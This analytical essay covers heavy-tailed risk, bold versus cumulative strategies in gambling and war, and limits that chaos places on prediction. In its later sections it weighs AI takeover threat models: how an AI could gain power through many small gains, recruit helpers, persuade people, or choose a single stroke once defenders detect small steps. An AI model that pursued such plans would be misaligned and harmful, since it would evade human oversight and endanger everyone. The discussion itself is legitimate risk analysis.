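The sandpile model is a grid onto which grains of sand fall one at a time. When a square holds four grains, it topples and passes one to each neighbour, which may topple in turn. Grains leave only at the edges. On a nearly empty grid, most grains stay where they land and the pile grows. On an overloaded grid, large avalanches carry sand away. The pile settles between these extremes, where each new grain causes one grain to leave on average. A grain that lands in the middle of a large grid needs many topplings to get out, so avalanches must sometimes be very large. Nobody can predict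 the size of the next avalanche without a complete map of the pile, but the average amount of sand that leaves equals the amount added.

Bak and others suggested that earthquakes, forest fires and many other systems work in the same way. The movement of the Earth's plates would slowly add strain, as falling grains add sand to the pile, and earthquakes would release it. This would explain why the Gutenberg–Richter law holds over such a wide range of magnitudes without anyone adjusting the forces.

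Piles of real grains do not always follow the model. Experiments in Oslo in the 1990s found the predicted avalanches in long-grained rice but not in rounder rice. Earthquake models are also disputed. *25 Years of Self-Organized Criticality* (2015) cites a 1993 exchange in which William Klein and John Rundle challenged a prominent one and Kim Christensen, one of its inventors, replied.

A power law is also weak evidence for criticality, because much simpler processes can produce one. Suppose a fire doubles in size every minute until rain puts it out, and the chance of rain each minute is one half. Half the fires at least double in size, a quarter reach four times their original size, and an eighth reach eight times. Their sizes follow a power law with α = 1, although nothing has brought the forest to a critical state.

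It is often unclear whether the data follow a power law. A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, but other curves can look straight over a limited range. One is the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve. In 2009, Aaron Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman applied stricter tests to 24 data sets and ruled out the power law in several. The choice of formula affects forecasts of giant events. *Stretched exponential distributions in Nature and Economy* notes that one alternative formula for earthquakes predicts a maximum size close to the largest already observed, and describes this result as unsuitable.

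Rejecting the power law doesn't guarantee that an average is reliable. A log-normal distribution always has a finite mean and variance, but if the natural logarithm of the size has a standard deviation of 3, the average of 8,000 draws still has a standard error about as large as the mean.

### A long peace or a lull

The great powers have not fought a war on the scale of the two world wars since 1945, a period historians call the long peace. Researchers disagree about whether large wars have become less likely or whether this is a quiet spell of the kind that a heavy-tailed distribution of war sizes produces by chance.

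The meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson argued that wars begin at random at a constant rate and that their sizes follow a power law. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) tested this on the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 that killed at least 1,000 people in battle. A new war began every 1.91 years on average. For the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, the tail exponent was about 0.53, low enough for the theoretical mean to be infinite. The median war killed 7,900 people in battle, while the Second World War killed 16.6 million.

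Clauset counted a war as large if it was in the deadliest quarter, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. Nineteen of these began in the 117 years before 1940 and five in the next 64. To test whether luck could explain the drop, he simulated many histories, keeping the real starting dates but drawing each war's size at random from the real sizes. In 62 percent of them, some period was at least as long and peaceful as the one after 1940. If large wars continued at the post-1940 rate, it would take about another hundred years to rule out luck by the usual statistical standard.

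The 62 percent is the chance of finding a quiet period anywhere in the record. If someone had chosen the years from 1940 to 2003 in advance, the chance that five or fewer of the 24 large wars would begin in them would have been only about 10 percent, assuming each war was equally likely to begin in any year. Even that would not be strong evidence of a change, and nobody chose the period in advance. But a test with so few large wars could easily miss a real decline. Clauset accepts that there may have been a change but argues that it cannot have been dramatic.

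Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, examined 565 conflicts over two thousand years, counting civilian deaths. They estimated a tail exponent of about 0.67. Conflicts that killed at least five million people were 93 years apart on average, so seven decades without one would prove little. They noted that the true mean must be finite, since a war cannot kill more people than exist. When they allowed for this limit and scaled past deaths to today's population, the mean for conflicts above 145,000 deaths was about 37 million, twice the historical average, which they took as evidence that the past average seriously understates the danger.

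The psychologist Steven Pinker, whose book *The Better Angels of Our Nature* made the decline of violence widely known, replied to an earlier version of Taleb's criticism in *Fooled by Belligerence*. He calls the long peace a fact about the past and denies that he predicted it would continue. He accepts that one cannot calculate a mean for distributions with such heavy tails. But he thinks luck is an unlikely explanation for the peace, because conscription, military spending as a share of GDP and territorial conquest also declined, and developed countries stopped planning for war with one another. He also says that war may have become less likely even if the worst possible war has become more destructive.

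Other statistical tests partly support him. In *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019) searched for dates when the distribution of war sizes changed, without choosing the dates beforehand. They found changes around 1910 and 1950, and possible ones in the 1830s and in 1994. This is evidence against a constant process, but it could mean that the years from 1910 to 1950 were unusually violent rather than that the years since have been unusually peaceful.

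The answer also depends on whether one counts deaths or divides them by world population. In *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, van Weezel (2020) examined 570 wars between and within states. The average estimated probability of a decline never exceeded 0.37 for raw deaths but rose above 0.66 for deaths per head, where the most likely date of the change was 1947. Clauset objects that dividing by world population assumes a war in Yemen should become deadlier when Canada's population grows. Deaths per head are still the better measure of the average person's risk of dying in a war.

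Recent figures make it harder to be confident that the peace will last. *UCDP*, a press release from Uppsala University's conflict data programme, reports that the number of conflicts between states rose from two in 2023 to eight in 2025, the most since the programme's records began in 1946. The programme includes conflicts with far fewer deaths than Clauset's minimum of 1,000, so these eight may not all be wars by his definition. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict trends*, puts total deaths in 2025 at more than 255,000 and attributes the high number of battle deaths mainly to three conflicts.

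Researchers have also studied how a few wars become so large. In 2003, the political scientist Lars-Erik Cederman compared wars to avalanches in a sandpile. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025), which he wrote with Clauset, Walter and colleagues, offers an explanation that needs no critical state. It tracked yearly battle deaths in wars from 1946 to 2008. In civil wars, a tenfold rise from one year to the next was about as likely as a tenfold fall, and the smaller sample of wars between states showed no clear difference. Repeated multiplication of this kind can produce a heavy tail, as in the example of the fires, and it leaves the final size of a war very uncertain even after fighting has begun.

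Keeping battle deaths below a million over the next fifty years is a coarse goal. At the historical rate, about 26 wars between states would begin in that time, give or take five. But preventing 25 of them would not achieve the goal if the remaining one became a world war.

### Signs that an average cannot be trusted

No single test is decisive, especially with little data, but these checks can reveal the problem:

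1. Divide the largest event by the total, and repeat this as more data arrive. If the mean is finite, the share should shrink towards zero. Cirillo and Taleb found no clear sign of this for war deaths scaled by population.
2. Remove the largest event and recalculate the average. Without the Sumatra earthquake, the average yearly energy release from 2000 to 2010 falls by more than a third.
3. Choose a series of rising thresholds and calculate how far, on average, the events above each one exceed it. If this excess keeps growing with the threshold, as it does for wars, the tail is probably heavy.
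4. Estimate the tail exponent and its margin of error. If it could be 1 or less, do not rely on the sample average. Then fit a log-normal distribution and a power law with an upper limit, to see whether the forecast depends on the choice.
5. End the record at several different dates. A risk estimate that changes greatly when one more decade is included depends too much on luck.
6. Work out what limits the largest possible event, and check whether the record contains several events near that limit. If it contains none, the past average is probably too low.
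7. Look for fluctuations that are becoming larger or taking longer to fade. The system may be approaching a critical point, where past averages are a poor guide.

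## The casino and the gambler: many small bets or one large one

A planner can often decide how much will depend on a single event, whereas nobody chose to have a few giant wars account for most battle deaths. A cumulative strategy produces its result by adding up many separate, partly independent actions. A single-stroke strategy depends on one action, or on one chain of steps that must all succeed. Roulette is a good way to compare them because the house and the gambler play the same game with opposite odds.

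### The house

An American roulette wheel has 18 red pockets, 18 black ones and 2 green ones. A gambler who bets one unit on red wins a unit with probability 18/38 and otherwise loses the one she bet, so the house gains 2/38 of a unit per bet on average. Each bet has a standard deviation of almost exactly one unit.

After 100 such bets, the house has an expected gain of about 5 units with a standard deviation of 10, and it is behind about 27 percent of the time. After 10,000 bets, the expected gain is 526 units and the standard deviation is only about 100. The manager can then count on a profit without predicting any spin, because the chance of being behind is about 1 in 15 million.

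If one gambler staked 10,000 units on a single spin, the house's expected gain would be the same, but it would have a 47 percent chance of losing 10,000 units. Limiting the size of bets keeps the house's income predictable.

### The gambler

Suppose a gambler has 10 units and needs 20. In the version that Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage made famous, as Shepp (2009) recounts, the gambler owes the money to the mafia, who will kill anyone who doesn't repay in full, so ending with 19 units is no better than ending with none.

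She could bet one unit at a time until she has either 20 units or nothing. Let p be her chance of winning a spin, q her chance of losing it, and f(x) her chance of success when she has x units. After the next spin she has either x + 1 or x − 1 units, so

f(x) = p f(x + 1) + q f(x − 1).

Rearranging this gives

f(x + 1) − f(x) = (q/p) × [f(x) − f(x − 1)].

Each extra unit therefore adds q/p times as much to her chance as the unit before it. In roulette, q/p is 10/9. Her chance is 0 with no money and 1 at the target, a, so adding up the contributions gives the gambler's-ruin formula:

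f(x) = [(q/p)ˣ − 1]/[(q/p)ᵃ − 1].

If she starts with 10 units and bets one at a time, her chance of reaching 20 is 26 percent. If she stakes all 10 on one spin, it is 47 percent. The difference is far greater with 100 units and a target of 200, where unit bets succeed about once in 38,000 attempts. The formula also covers larger bets, since betting 10 units at a time to turn 100 into 200 is equivalent to betting one at a time to turn 10 into 20.

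| Size of each bet | Gambler's chance of turning 100 into 200 | Chance for a player with the house's odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 38,000 | All but 1 in 38,000 |
| 10 | 26% | 74% |
| 50 | 45% | 55% |
| 100 | 47% | 53% |

Small bets hurt the gambler because she makes so many of them. Starting with 10 units, she makes about 92 unit bets on average before she finishes. She loses an average of 1/19 of a unit on each, or 4.8 units in total. If she stakes all 10 units on a single bet, her average loss is only 0.5 units.

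Dubins and Savage proved that no strategy beats bold play in an unfair game of this kind. In bold play, as Siegrist defines it in *How to Gamble If You Must*, the gambler stakes everything at each turn, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. With 15 units and a target of 20, she stakes 5, and if she loses, she stakes the remaining 10. Bold play gets her to the target 72 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for unit bets. Some other strategies do as well as bold play.

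The advice is reversed in a favourable game, where Siegrist shows that timid play (always making the smallest allowed bet) is optimal and that the chance of success approaches certainty as the bets get smaller. The side with the edge therefore does better with many small bets, and the other side with one large bet. Similarly, *Two-person red-and-black with bet-dependent win probabilities* finds that when two players face each other, the one with the worse odds plays boldly in equilibrium and the favoured one plays timidly.

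Whether bold play is optimal depends on the rules. Heath, Pruitt and Sudderth (1972), in *Subfair red-and-black with a limit*, showed that it is not always best when the house caps the stakes. Chen (2012) discusses a target that rises with inflation. Bold play is still optimal in that case at even money, but not always at other odds, which is surprising because inflation ought to make the gambler hurry.

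Bold play still loses money on average. It is the best choice for a gambler who must reach the target, but one who would be glad to keep 10 units does better not to play.

### Chains and repeated attempts

Many plans consist of steps instead of bets. If a plan has 20 independent steps, each with a 90 percent chance of success, and any failure ruins the plan, its chance of success is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. To raise that to 88 percent, each step would need about a 99.4 percent chance of success.

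Another planner makes 20 independent attempts, each with a 10 percent chance of success, and needs only one to succeed. All 20 fail with probability 0.9²⁰, so she has about an 88 percent chance of success. Her plan is much more likely to work than the other planner's, even though each of her attempts is much less likely to succeed.

Correlated failures change both results. Suppose that half the time a shared condition makes every step in the chain succeed, and otherwise each step succeeds independently 80 percent of the time. Each step still works 90 percent of the time overall. For the repeated attempts, suppose that half the time a shared obstacle blocks them all, and otherwise each succeeds independently 20 percent of the time.

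| How failures are related | Chain of 20 steps at 90% | At least one success in 20 attempts at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 12% | 88% |
| Partly shared | 51% | 49% |
| Completely shared | 90% | 10% |

Correlation helps a chain, where every step must succeed, because it concentrates the failures in fewer runs, and a chain that breaks twice is no worse than one that breaks once. It hurts repeated attempts, where one success is enough, because they tend to fail together. A locksmith who tries 20 copies of the same wrong key has in effect made only one attempt. This comparison assumes that the success rate of each step or attempt stays the same. A new danger that could stop the whole plan, such as a power cut, would lower that rate and hurt both.

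A planner can also make a chain more reliable by retrying failed steps, even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed. Whether she can retry matters more than the number of steps. If she can retry each failed step once, with the same independent chance of success, each step succeeds 99 percent of the time and the whole chain succeeds 82 percent of the time.

### Good odds and ruin

Even with a favourable edge, a house that takes only unit bets needs a reserve, because it can still lose everything. If it starts with 10 units and faces an endless supply of gamblers, it has a 35 percent chance of eventually going bankrupt, according to the limit of the ruin formula. With 100 units, the chance is 1 in 38,000.

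An investor who repeatedly stakes everything will almost certainly go broke, even when the odds favor her. Suppose she can repeatedly make an even-money bet that she wins 60 percent of the time. If she stakes all her wealth on each of 20 bets, she ends up with 38 times her starting wealth on average. But she keeps any money only if she wins all 20, which happens about once in 27,000 attempts and leaves her with about a million times what she started with.

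### The Kelly rule

In 1956 John Kelly, a colleague of the information theorist Claude Shannon, worked out what share of her wealth such an investor should stake to make it grow fastest in the long run. If she stakes a fraction f each time, a win multiplies her wealth by 1 + f and a loss by 1 − f. Over many bets, she wins a share close to p of them, so the logarithm of her wealth grows per bet by about

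p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f).

This is largest when f = 2p − 1, which *A Quantum Double-or-Nothing Game* gives as the rule for an even-money bet. If p is 0.6, she should stake 20 percent. These are the results for 100 bets, as multiples of her starting wealth:

| Share staked each time | Average result | Median result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| 20% | 51 | 7.5 |
| 40% | 2,200 | 0.78 |
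| 100% | 83 million | 0 |

An investor who stakes 40 percent has a much higher average because of a few extremely lucky runs, but more often than not she loses money on a series of favorable bets. For a roulette player, 2p − 1 is negative, so under the Kelly rule she should not bet at all. Kelly's rule does not contradict bold play, because Kelly wanted growth over many bets, while the gambler in debt to the mafia needs to reach a target.

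### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson spent decades attacking the idea that everyone should follow the Kelly rule. In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971), he argued that the strategy with the fastest long-run growth need not give the best expected result by the investor's own standards. But in *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979, reprinted in 2011), he conceded that over enough bets a Kelly investor would almost certainly end up richer than Samuelson himself would.

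He argued that the remaining small probability can matter a great deal. A charity that can use every euro equally well cares about the average, so of the stakes in the table it would choose 100 percent, despite the near certainty of ruin. A cautious pensioner would stake less than Kelly recommends, because she cares more about the bad runs.

The Economist's *When does the case for long-term investment make sense?* retells a similar quarrel between Samuelson and a colleague who refused a single favourable bet but said he would accept a hundred of them. Suppose each toss of a coin wins 200 dollars or loses 100. Someone who takes a hundred tosses has only about a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing money, but could lose 10,000 dollars, whereas a single toss can lose only 100. Ross (1999) replied that taking a long series of good bets is compatible with ordinary theories of rational choice.

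The economist William Ziemba, who defends Kelly betting, agrees that Samuelson's points are correct in theory. *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (Ziemba, 2016) describes a simulation in which 1,000 investors each started with 1,000 dollars and made 700 bets, with an average profit of 14 percent of the stake on each bet. With Kelly betting, the median investor finished with 17,269 dollars, and 166 investors finished with more than 100,000. But 130 made no profit, and the unluckiest had 18 dollars left. When the investors staked half as much, the median fell to 8,043 dollars, but only 46 made no profit and the worst result was 145 dollars.

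*On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* adds that in risky ventures, the "long run" in which Kelly investors come out ahead can be very long. A steady edge and moderate stakes usually make wealth grow, as Kelly's defenders say, but Samuelson is right that this doesn't settle how much risk someone should take. An agent with an edge might still gamble everything if it valued only the average outcome.

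### Submarines and island landings

War is a less exact comparison than roulette. Jones (2025) recounts how J. C. Wylie, an American naval officer, distinguished two strategies that the United States used against Japan in the Second World War. The landings on one Pacific island after another were a sequential strategy, in which each step depended on the one before, while the submarine attacks on Japanese merchant ships were a cumulative strategy, in which no attack depended on another. Wylie called each attack "no more than a single statistic" (quoted in Eno, 2018, *The Whipsaw at Work*).

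In one night, the submarine *Silversides* sank three ships totalling 7,192 tons, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *America's Undersea War on Shipping*. That was less than a thousandth of Japan's 10 million tons of merchant shipping, and the war would hardly have changed if the captain had missed. But 465 captains took part in the campaign. Jones reports that submarines eventually sank 55 percent of the tonnage. Eno says 90 percent, though that figure probably includes ships sunk by aircraft and mines. Wylie thought the losses became decisive at some point, though nobody could say exactly when.

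It is harder to tell whether the submarines could have won alone. Wylie's 1952 lecture at the Naval War College, *Maritime Strategy*, called economic suffocation the main reason Japan gave in. But he also thought sea power usually wins by combining slow pressure with a few critical thrusts, which succeed only because of the pressure. *The Insurgents' Playbook* (The Diplomat, 2013) interprets his theory to mean that cumulative operations are useful but cannot decide a war alone. It suggests that successful insurgents start with scattered attacks and later switch to a sequential campaign. In the Pacific, both strategies ran at once and helped each other. Submarines deprived Japanese garrisons of supplies, while captured islands gave American bombers bases for attacking Japan and mining its waters. The case therefore shows that small independent gains can add up to an enormous effect, but not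 that they could have replaced the landings.

CIMSEC's *Re-Envisioned Pacific* explains that the attacks also met less resistance because Japan was slow to assign escorts to its convoys, and that the Americans were reading Japan's coded shipping messages. The attacks were separate, but they could have failed together, because a change of code would have made every submarine less effective at once.

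### Intricate takeover plans

Some stories about dangerous artificial intelligence rely on a very long chain of events. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), written mainly by Heninger and Johnson, describes one in which a confined AI says something that slightly changes your tone of voice when you speak to the next person. This sets off a chain that no human could follow, ending with factories building the means to kill everyone. Heninger and Johnson call this kind of plan ridiculous because the outcome will at some point depend on something that chaos makes unpredictable. They had heard such stories but found no written example, and they say the point is not crucial for many people.

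The objection is sound for a plan that depends on five people in turn reacting in one particular way, when each would do so one time in ten. If the AI cannot predict their reactions any better than that, the plan works once in 100,000 attempts.

The same objection does not apply to a plan that accepts many substitutes. If an AI needs help from any five of a thousand people, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of agreeing, it has a 97 percent chance of getting enough helpers, even though it can't know who they will be. An AI that made 10,000 small trades, each with the edge a casino has at roulette, could likewise count on a profit without knowing which trades would succeed.

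A plan can also have many steps without being fragile. Heninger and Johnson themselves note that people who keep adjusting what they do can partly control chaotic weather, for example by seeding clouds. An AI that watches the results and tries again after a failure needs to predict only as far as its next correction.

Chaos is therefore a good argument against an AI taking over through one unbroken chain of exact predictions, but not against plans built from many small gains. Those plans still need an edge, and we can't determine from chaos whether an AI would have one.

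### What could force a single stroke

The most obvious reason to avoid a cumulative plan is that people are likely to resist it. In the example with a thousand people, about 990 refuse to help. If each of them has a 1 percent chance of raising the alarm, the chance that nobody does is about 1 in 20,000. Ordinary business carries much less of this risk, since a customer who declines an offer has no reason to call the police.

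Suppose a single stroke would work 30 percent of the time, while the alternative needs 100 small gains, each certain to succeed unless defenders notice and stop the plan. If the chance of being stopped is 0.1 percent at each step, the cumulative plan works 90 percent of the time. At 1 percent, it works 37 percent of the time, and at 5 percent, less than 1 percent of the time. The single stroke becomes the better choice once the risk per step exceeds about 1.2 percent. Defenders who get better at noticing small gains can therefore stop a cumulative plan, but they also give a determined opponent a reason to try the single stroke instead.

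A deadline can have the same effect. So can a rival who is growing stronger, or a goal that allows no partial success, such as repaying the mafia. Without such pressure, an agent with poor odds may do best not to try.

Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 resembles bold play by the weaker side. Jones reports Wylie's view that Japan wanted a limited war for control of East Asia but lacked the strength to keep it limited. Japan had achieved its first objectives by early 1942. But the United States could keep fighting, so the attack led to a long war, which favoured the stronger side.

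## Chess and pinball: whether winning requires foreseeing the moves

A casino can profit without predicting any spin, because the spins are independent. In chess, every move depends on the ones before it, yet a spectator who can't predict the moves can often predict the winner. Pinball seems to be the opposite case, because the ball obeys simple geometry but nobody can predict where it will be after about a dozen bounces.

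### Forecasting a winner from ratings

Chess players have ratings on a scale that the physicist Arpad Elo devised. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half.

| Rating gap | Expected score | Ratio of the two players' scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 to 1 |
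| 200 | 0.76 | about 3 to 1 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 10 to 1 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 100 to 1 |

An expected score of 0.76 could mean 76 wins and 24 losses in a hundred games, or 52 wins and 48 draws. The formula uses only the two players' ratings.

*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* puts the chess program Stockfish's rating at about 3700 and Magnus Carlsen's human record at 2882. By the Elo formula, Stockfish would outscore Carlsen at his peak by about 110 to 1. This is an extrapolation, since chess programs earn their ratings mostly against other programs.

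### Kasparov and the drive to the airport

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov is a better player than some lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky was too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves, and in any position he would guess the same move for both. But he could still make a testable prediction based on his belief, that a game between them would end in one of the vast number of positions that count as wins for Kasparov.

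In his other example, a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive, and he would predict the same if the friend lived in a different district. He only needs to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough and knows the roads.

One reader objected that a pinball also reaches the hole at the bottom by an unpredictable path, even though gravity isn't intelligent. Another replied that gravity never makes water climb a small rise to reach a longer slope beyond it. A driver who finds a road closed takes another route, whereas a pinball stops if the hole is blocked.

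A third reader thought the situation was less mysterious than Yudkowsky made it sound. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the temperature of the room, but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in it. The thermostat adjusts the heating to offset these changes and keep the temperature the same. This seems right, and the example also shows when such forecasts fail. If the heater is too weak for a very cold night, the room will be cold however well the thermostat works.

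### Easy calls and hard calls

Yudkowsky and Soares restated the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which claims that a superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. They divide predictions into easy calls and hard calls. Adler's *Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains hard calls as essentially chaotic, because small changes in the world could change the answer, and easy calls as predictions about endpoints. Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes the book's examples. Nobody knows which numbers will win the lottery, but your ticket almost certainly won't. Nobody can calculate where each molecule of an ice cube in hot water will end up, but the ice will melt. As the book puts it, "we know where almost all paths lead". Its chess example of an easy call is that Stockfish will beat you.

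According to the book, that a superintelligence could defeat humanity is a "very easy call", but how it would do so is a hard one. Predictions about the lottery ticket rest on arithmetic, those about the ice cube on physics, and those about Stockfish on a long record of games, but there is no record of conflicts between humanity and a superintelligence. The policy website Lawfare lists whether a misaligned AI would actually succeed as one of three questions the book leaves open. Quirk accepts that a superintelligence could win but is less convinced that it would choose to fight.

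Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that even easy calls can go wrong. When the flight attendant Vesna Vulović's plane broke up in the air in 1972, anyone would have predicted that she would die, but she survived.

Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* finds a tension in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They write that nobody, however clever, could have predicted the peacock's tail, because evolution would turn out differently each time. Yet they expect an AI to invent custom life forms quickly. The two claims are compatible, since an engineer can design an organism without predicting what evolution would have produced. But a designer who can't fully predict how an organism will behave has to build and test it, which makes the speed doubtful.

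### Twelve bounces

In 2023, Heninger worked out for AI Impacts how quickly a pinball becomes unpredictable. He considered three round discs in a triangle, each with a radius R of 2 centimetres and at least L = 5 centimetres from the next. The board is flat and frictionless, and the ball loses no speed when it bounces. Two balls start on parallel paths a tiny distance apart.

1. A ball whose path would pass the disc's centre at a distance b hits the disc where the surface is tilted by an angle θ, with b = R sin θ.
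2. If the other ball's path is shifted by db, it hits where the tilt differs by dθ = db/(R cos θ). Since cos θ is never more than 1, this is at least db/R.
3. Each ball leaves the surface at the same angle at which it arrived, so their new directions differ by 2dθ.
4. By the time they have travelled the distance L to the next disc, they are at least 2L dθ apart.

Hence

new gap ≥ (2L/R) × old gap = 5 × old gap.

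If the starting positions of two balls differ by the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, the difference grows by a factor of at least 5¹², or about 244 million, in 12 bounces. The balls are then at least 2.4 centimetres apart, so if one hits the centre of a disc, the other misses it completely. With a starting difference of a tenth of a millimetre, this takes four bounces, and with a thousandth of a millimetre, it takes seven.

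Heninger is too strict in treating the width of an atom as a limit set by quantum mechanics, because the uncertainty principle restricts a heavy ball far less than it restricts an atom. For an 80-gram ball moving at one metre per second, the same calculation gives a limit of about 22 bounces instead of 12. But real balls and discs are uneven at the scale of atoms, and a limit of 22 would support his argument almost as well.

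Some people are nevertheless much better at pinball than others. Heninger explains that professionals catch the ball with the flippers and aim it up a ramp that scores many points and returns the ball to the flippers. They keep it away from the parts of the board where its motion is chaotic. Some ramps release extra balls after a few uses, and he guesses that designers added this to bring the chaos back.

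### Ceilings on skill

Heninger and Johnson, writing for AI Impacts, use three games to ask how far a machine could surpass people. Tic-tac-toe leaves almost no room for improvement because nearly everyone can force a draw. Chess leaves a lot, and the best programs have beaten the best humans since 1997. In pinball, nobody can plan a shot that bounces more than a few times, so an AI would have to win by reacting faster or by avoiding the chaotic parts of the board.

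They conclude that even unlimited intelligence reaches a ceiling in any skill that depends on predicting chaotic motion. They don't claim that intelligence is useless for such skills, since a machine might still predict the statistics of a chaotic system better than people can, if those statistics are stable.

To see the effect of such a ceiling, suppose that a coin toss decides half of all chess games and the players decide the rest. An 800-point rating advantage would then give an expected score of 0.745 per game, about the same as a 186-point advantage in ordinary chess, where 800 points gives 0.99. No player could expect more than 0.75. Over a hundred games, though, the better player would still be almost certain to come out ahead.

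### Avoiding or controlling the chaos

Critics pointed out that Heninger's own description of professional pinball players weakens his claim that someone who can't predict what will happen can't plan a strategy that works consistently. The professionals plan such strategies by choosing shots they can predict. Someone planning in the real world can likewise reject any plan that depends on an unpredictable step, if a better one is available.

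A planner can also correct errors as they arise. If a machine nudged the pinball after each bounce to bring the error back to a tenth of a millimetre, and each bounce multiplied the error by about five, the error would never grow much beyond half a millimetre, however many times the ball bounced. Sometimes the correction needs no measurements. A pendulum balanced upside down normally falls over, but it stays up if its pivot vibrates fast enough.

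These corrections have to come faster than the errors grow and act on whatever is causing the errors. A pinball player who may touch only the flippers can't nudge the ball between the discs. An opponent may also make corrections. If a city's engineers keep adjusting the traffic lights to prevent jams, an outsider who wants a jam has to overcome their adjustments as well as the chaos.

Another objection is that if chaos kept intelligent beings from achieving difficult goals, it would have kept people from landing on the Moon. The Moon landing shows that chaos doesn't rule out great achievements in general, but Heninger and Johnson argued only that some skills have low ceilings. The disagreement is about how many useful skills have low ceilings, and whether people are already close to those ceilings.

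### How much room is left

Chaos would protect people from a more intelligent opponent only if every plan that could beat them depended on something unpredictable. Nobody has measured how many of the world's regularities remain undiscovered, but past progress gives little reason to think people have found most of them.

Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* tries to estimate how much better predictions of world events could get. It starts from a 2010 study by Daniel Reeves and colleagues, in which prediction markets, where people bet on future events, beat simple statistical models by only 3 percent for sports and 6 percent for film revenues. The rest may have been unpredictable, but sports leagues deliberately keep their teams evenly matched, and good forecasters have improved on guessing 50 percent about three times as much in world affairs as in sports.

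The essay then makes three guesses about how accurate the best possible forecaster would be, based on earlier advances in forecasting and chess. In 1997, chess programs could not give a top human a one-pawn advantage and still win, but they can now give about 2.4 pawns. For events that a market gives a 50 percent chance and that later happen, the three imagined forecasters would have given average chances of 54, 56 and 62 percent.

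Even the lowest of these would be a large advantage in betting. A forecaster could average 54 percent by correctly sorting such questions into two equal groups, one with a 64 percent chance and one with a 36 percent chance. Someone who bet accordingly at the market's price would win 64 percent of the time, while a casino wins about 53 percent of bets on red. The essay describes its numbers as rough, so they illustrate how much a small improvement could be worth and don't predict its size.

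### Short and long horizons

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that intelligence gives less of an advantage in pursuing long-term goals, because detailed prediction works only over short periods and even the best planners have to rely on rules of thumb beyond that. AI Impacts reports that their evidence includes Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They expect that a chief executive with specialised AI advisers could compete with an AI that ran a company by itself.

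AI Impacts agrees that extra intelligence brings smaller gains where the future is chaotic. In the coin-toss version of chess, for example, raising a player's advantage from 400 to 800 points adds 0.04 to the expected score, compared with 0.08 in ordinary chess. But AI Impacts doubts that people with AI advisers could keep up with a superintelligence, because they are bad at many things that aren't inherently unpredictable. Finding good rules of thumb is also difficult in itself.

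The Swedish data are weak evidence. If voters and company boards also look for charisma, they will sometimes choose a less intelligent candidate, even if intelligence helps just as much in those jobs. The data also cover only people, so we can infer little from them about what a much more intelligent machine could do.

### Are people like pinballs?

The answer matters most for human reactions, since anyone fighting or persuading people has to anticipate them. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reviews the evidence and finds both chaotic and orderly behaviour at every scale, from single nerve cells to traffic. In one experiment, researchers flashed light at the retinas of salamanders and people. Up to nine flashes a second, the nerve cells responded to each flash the same way. Above nine, their response repeated every two flashes, above twelve it repeated every four, and above fifteen it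 was chaotic.

Recordings from the whole brain are harder to interpret. During an epileptic seizure, brain activity is clearly chaotic, and errors in predicting it double in less than about half a second. Researchers disagree about whether the irregularity of normal brain activity is chaos or noise.

AI Impacts concludes that nobody could completely predict or control a human brain. If chaos amplified disturbances up from single atoms, a controller would have to make atomic-scale corrections inside the head. Outside influence would be easier if the disturbances averaged out at an intermediate level, such as whole nerve cells. Either way, an AI could not find the perfect argument by testing messages on an exact simulation of someone, because the simulation would stop matching the real brain within about a second.

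Much persuasion doesn't require simulating anyone's brain. The people in the retina experiment described the fastest flashes as "flickering", so a researcher could predict their answer without predicting the chaotic activity of their nerve cells. GPT-4 ranked the average effects of survey messages well without modeling anyone's neurons. AI Impacts suggests that people may still have an advantage in understanding one another, because they have similar brains and can imagine themselves in another person's place. It also proposed studying the most effective brainwashing that people have achieved, but had not done so. Nobody yet knows whether the reactions that would decide a conflict, such as a general's response to an ambiguous attack, are predictable.

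### From a board game to a conflict

Winning at chess is a coarse goal, meaning that many different games lead to it, so a spectator can forecast the winner without forecasting the moves. But a win for Mr. G would be just as coarse as a win for Kasparov, so the reason to bet on Kasparov is his record against other players, under the same rules and with equal pieces.

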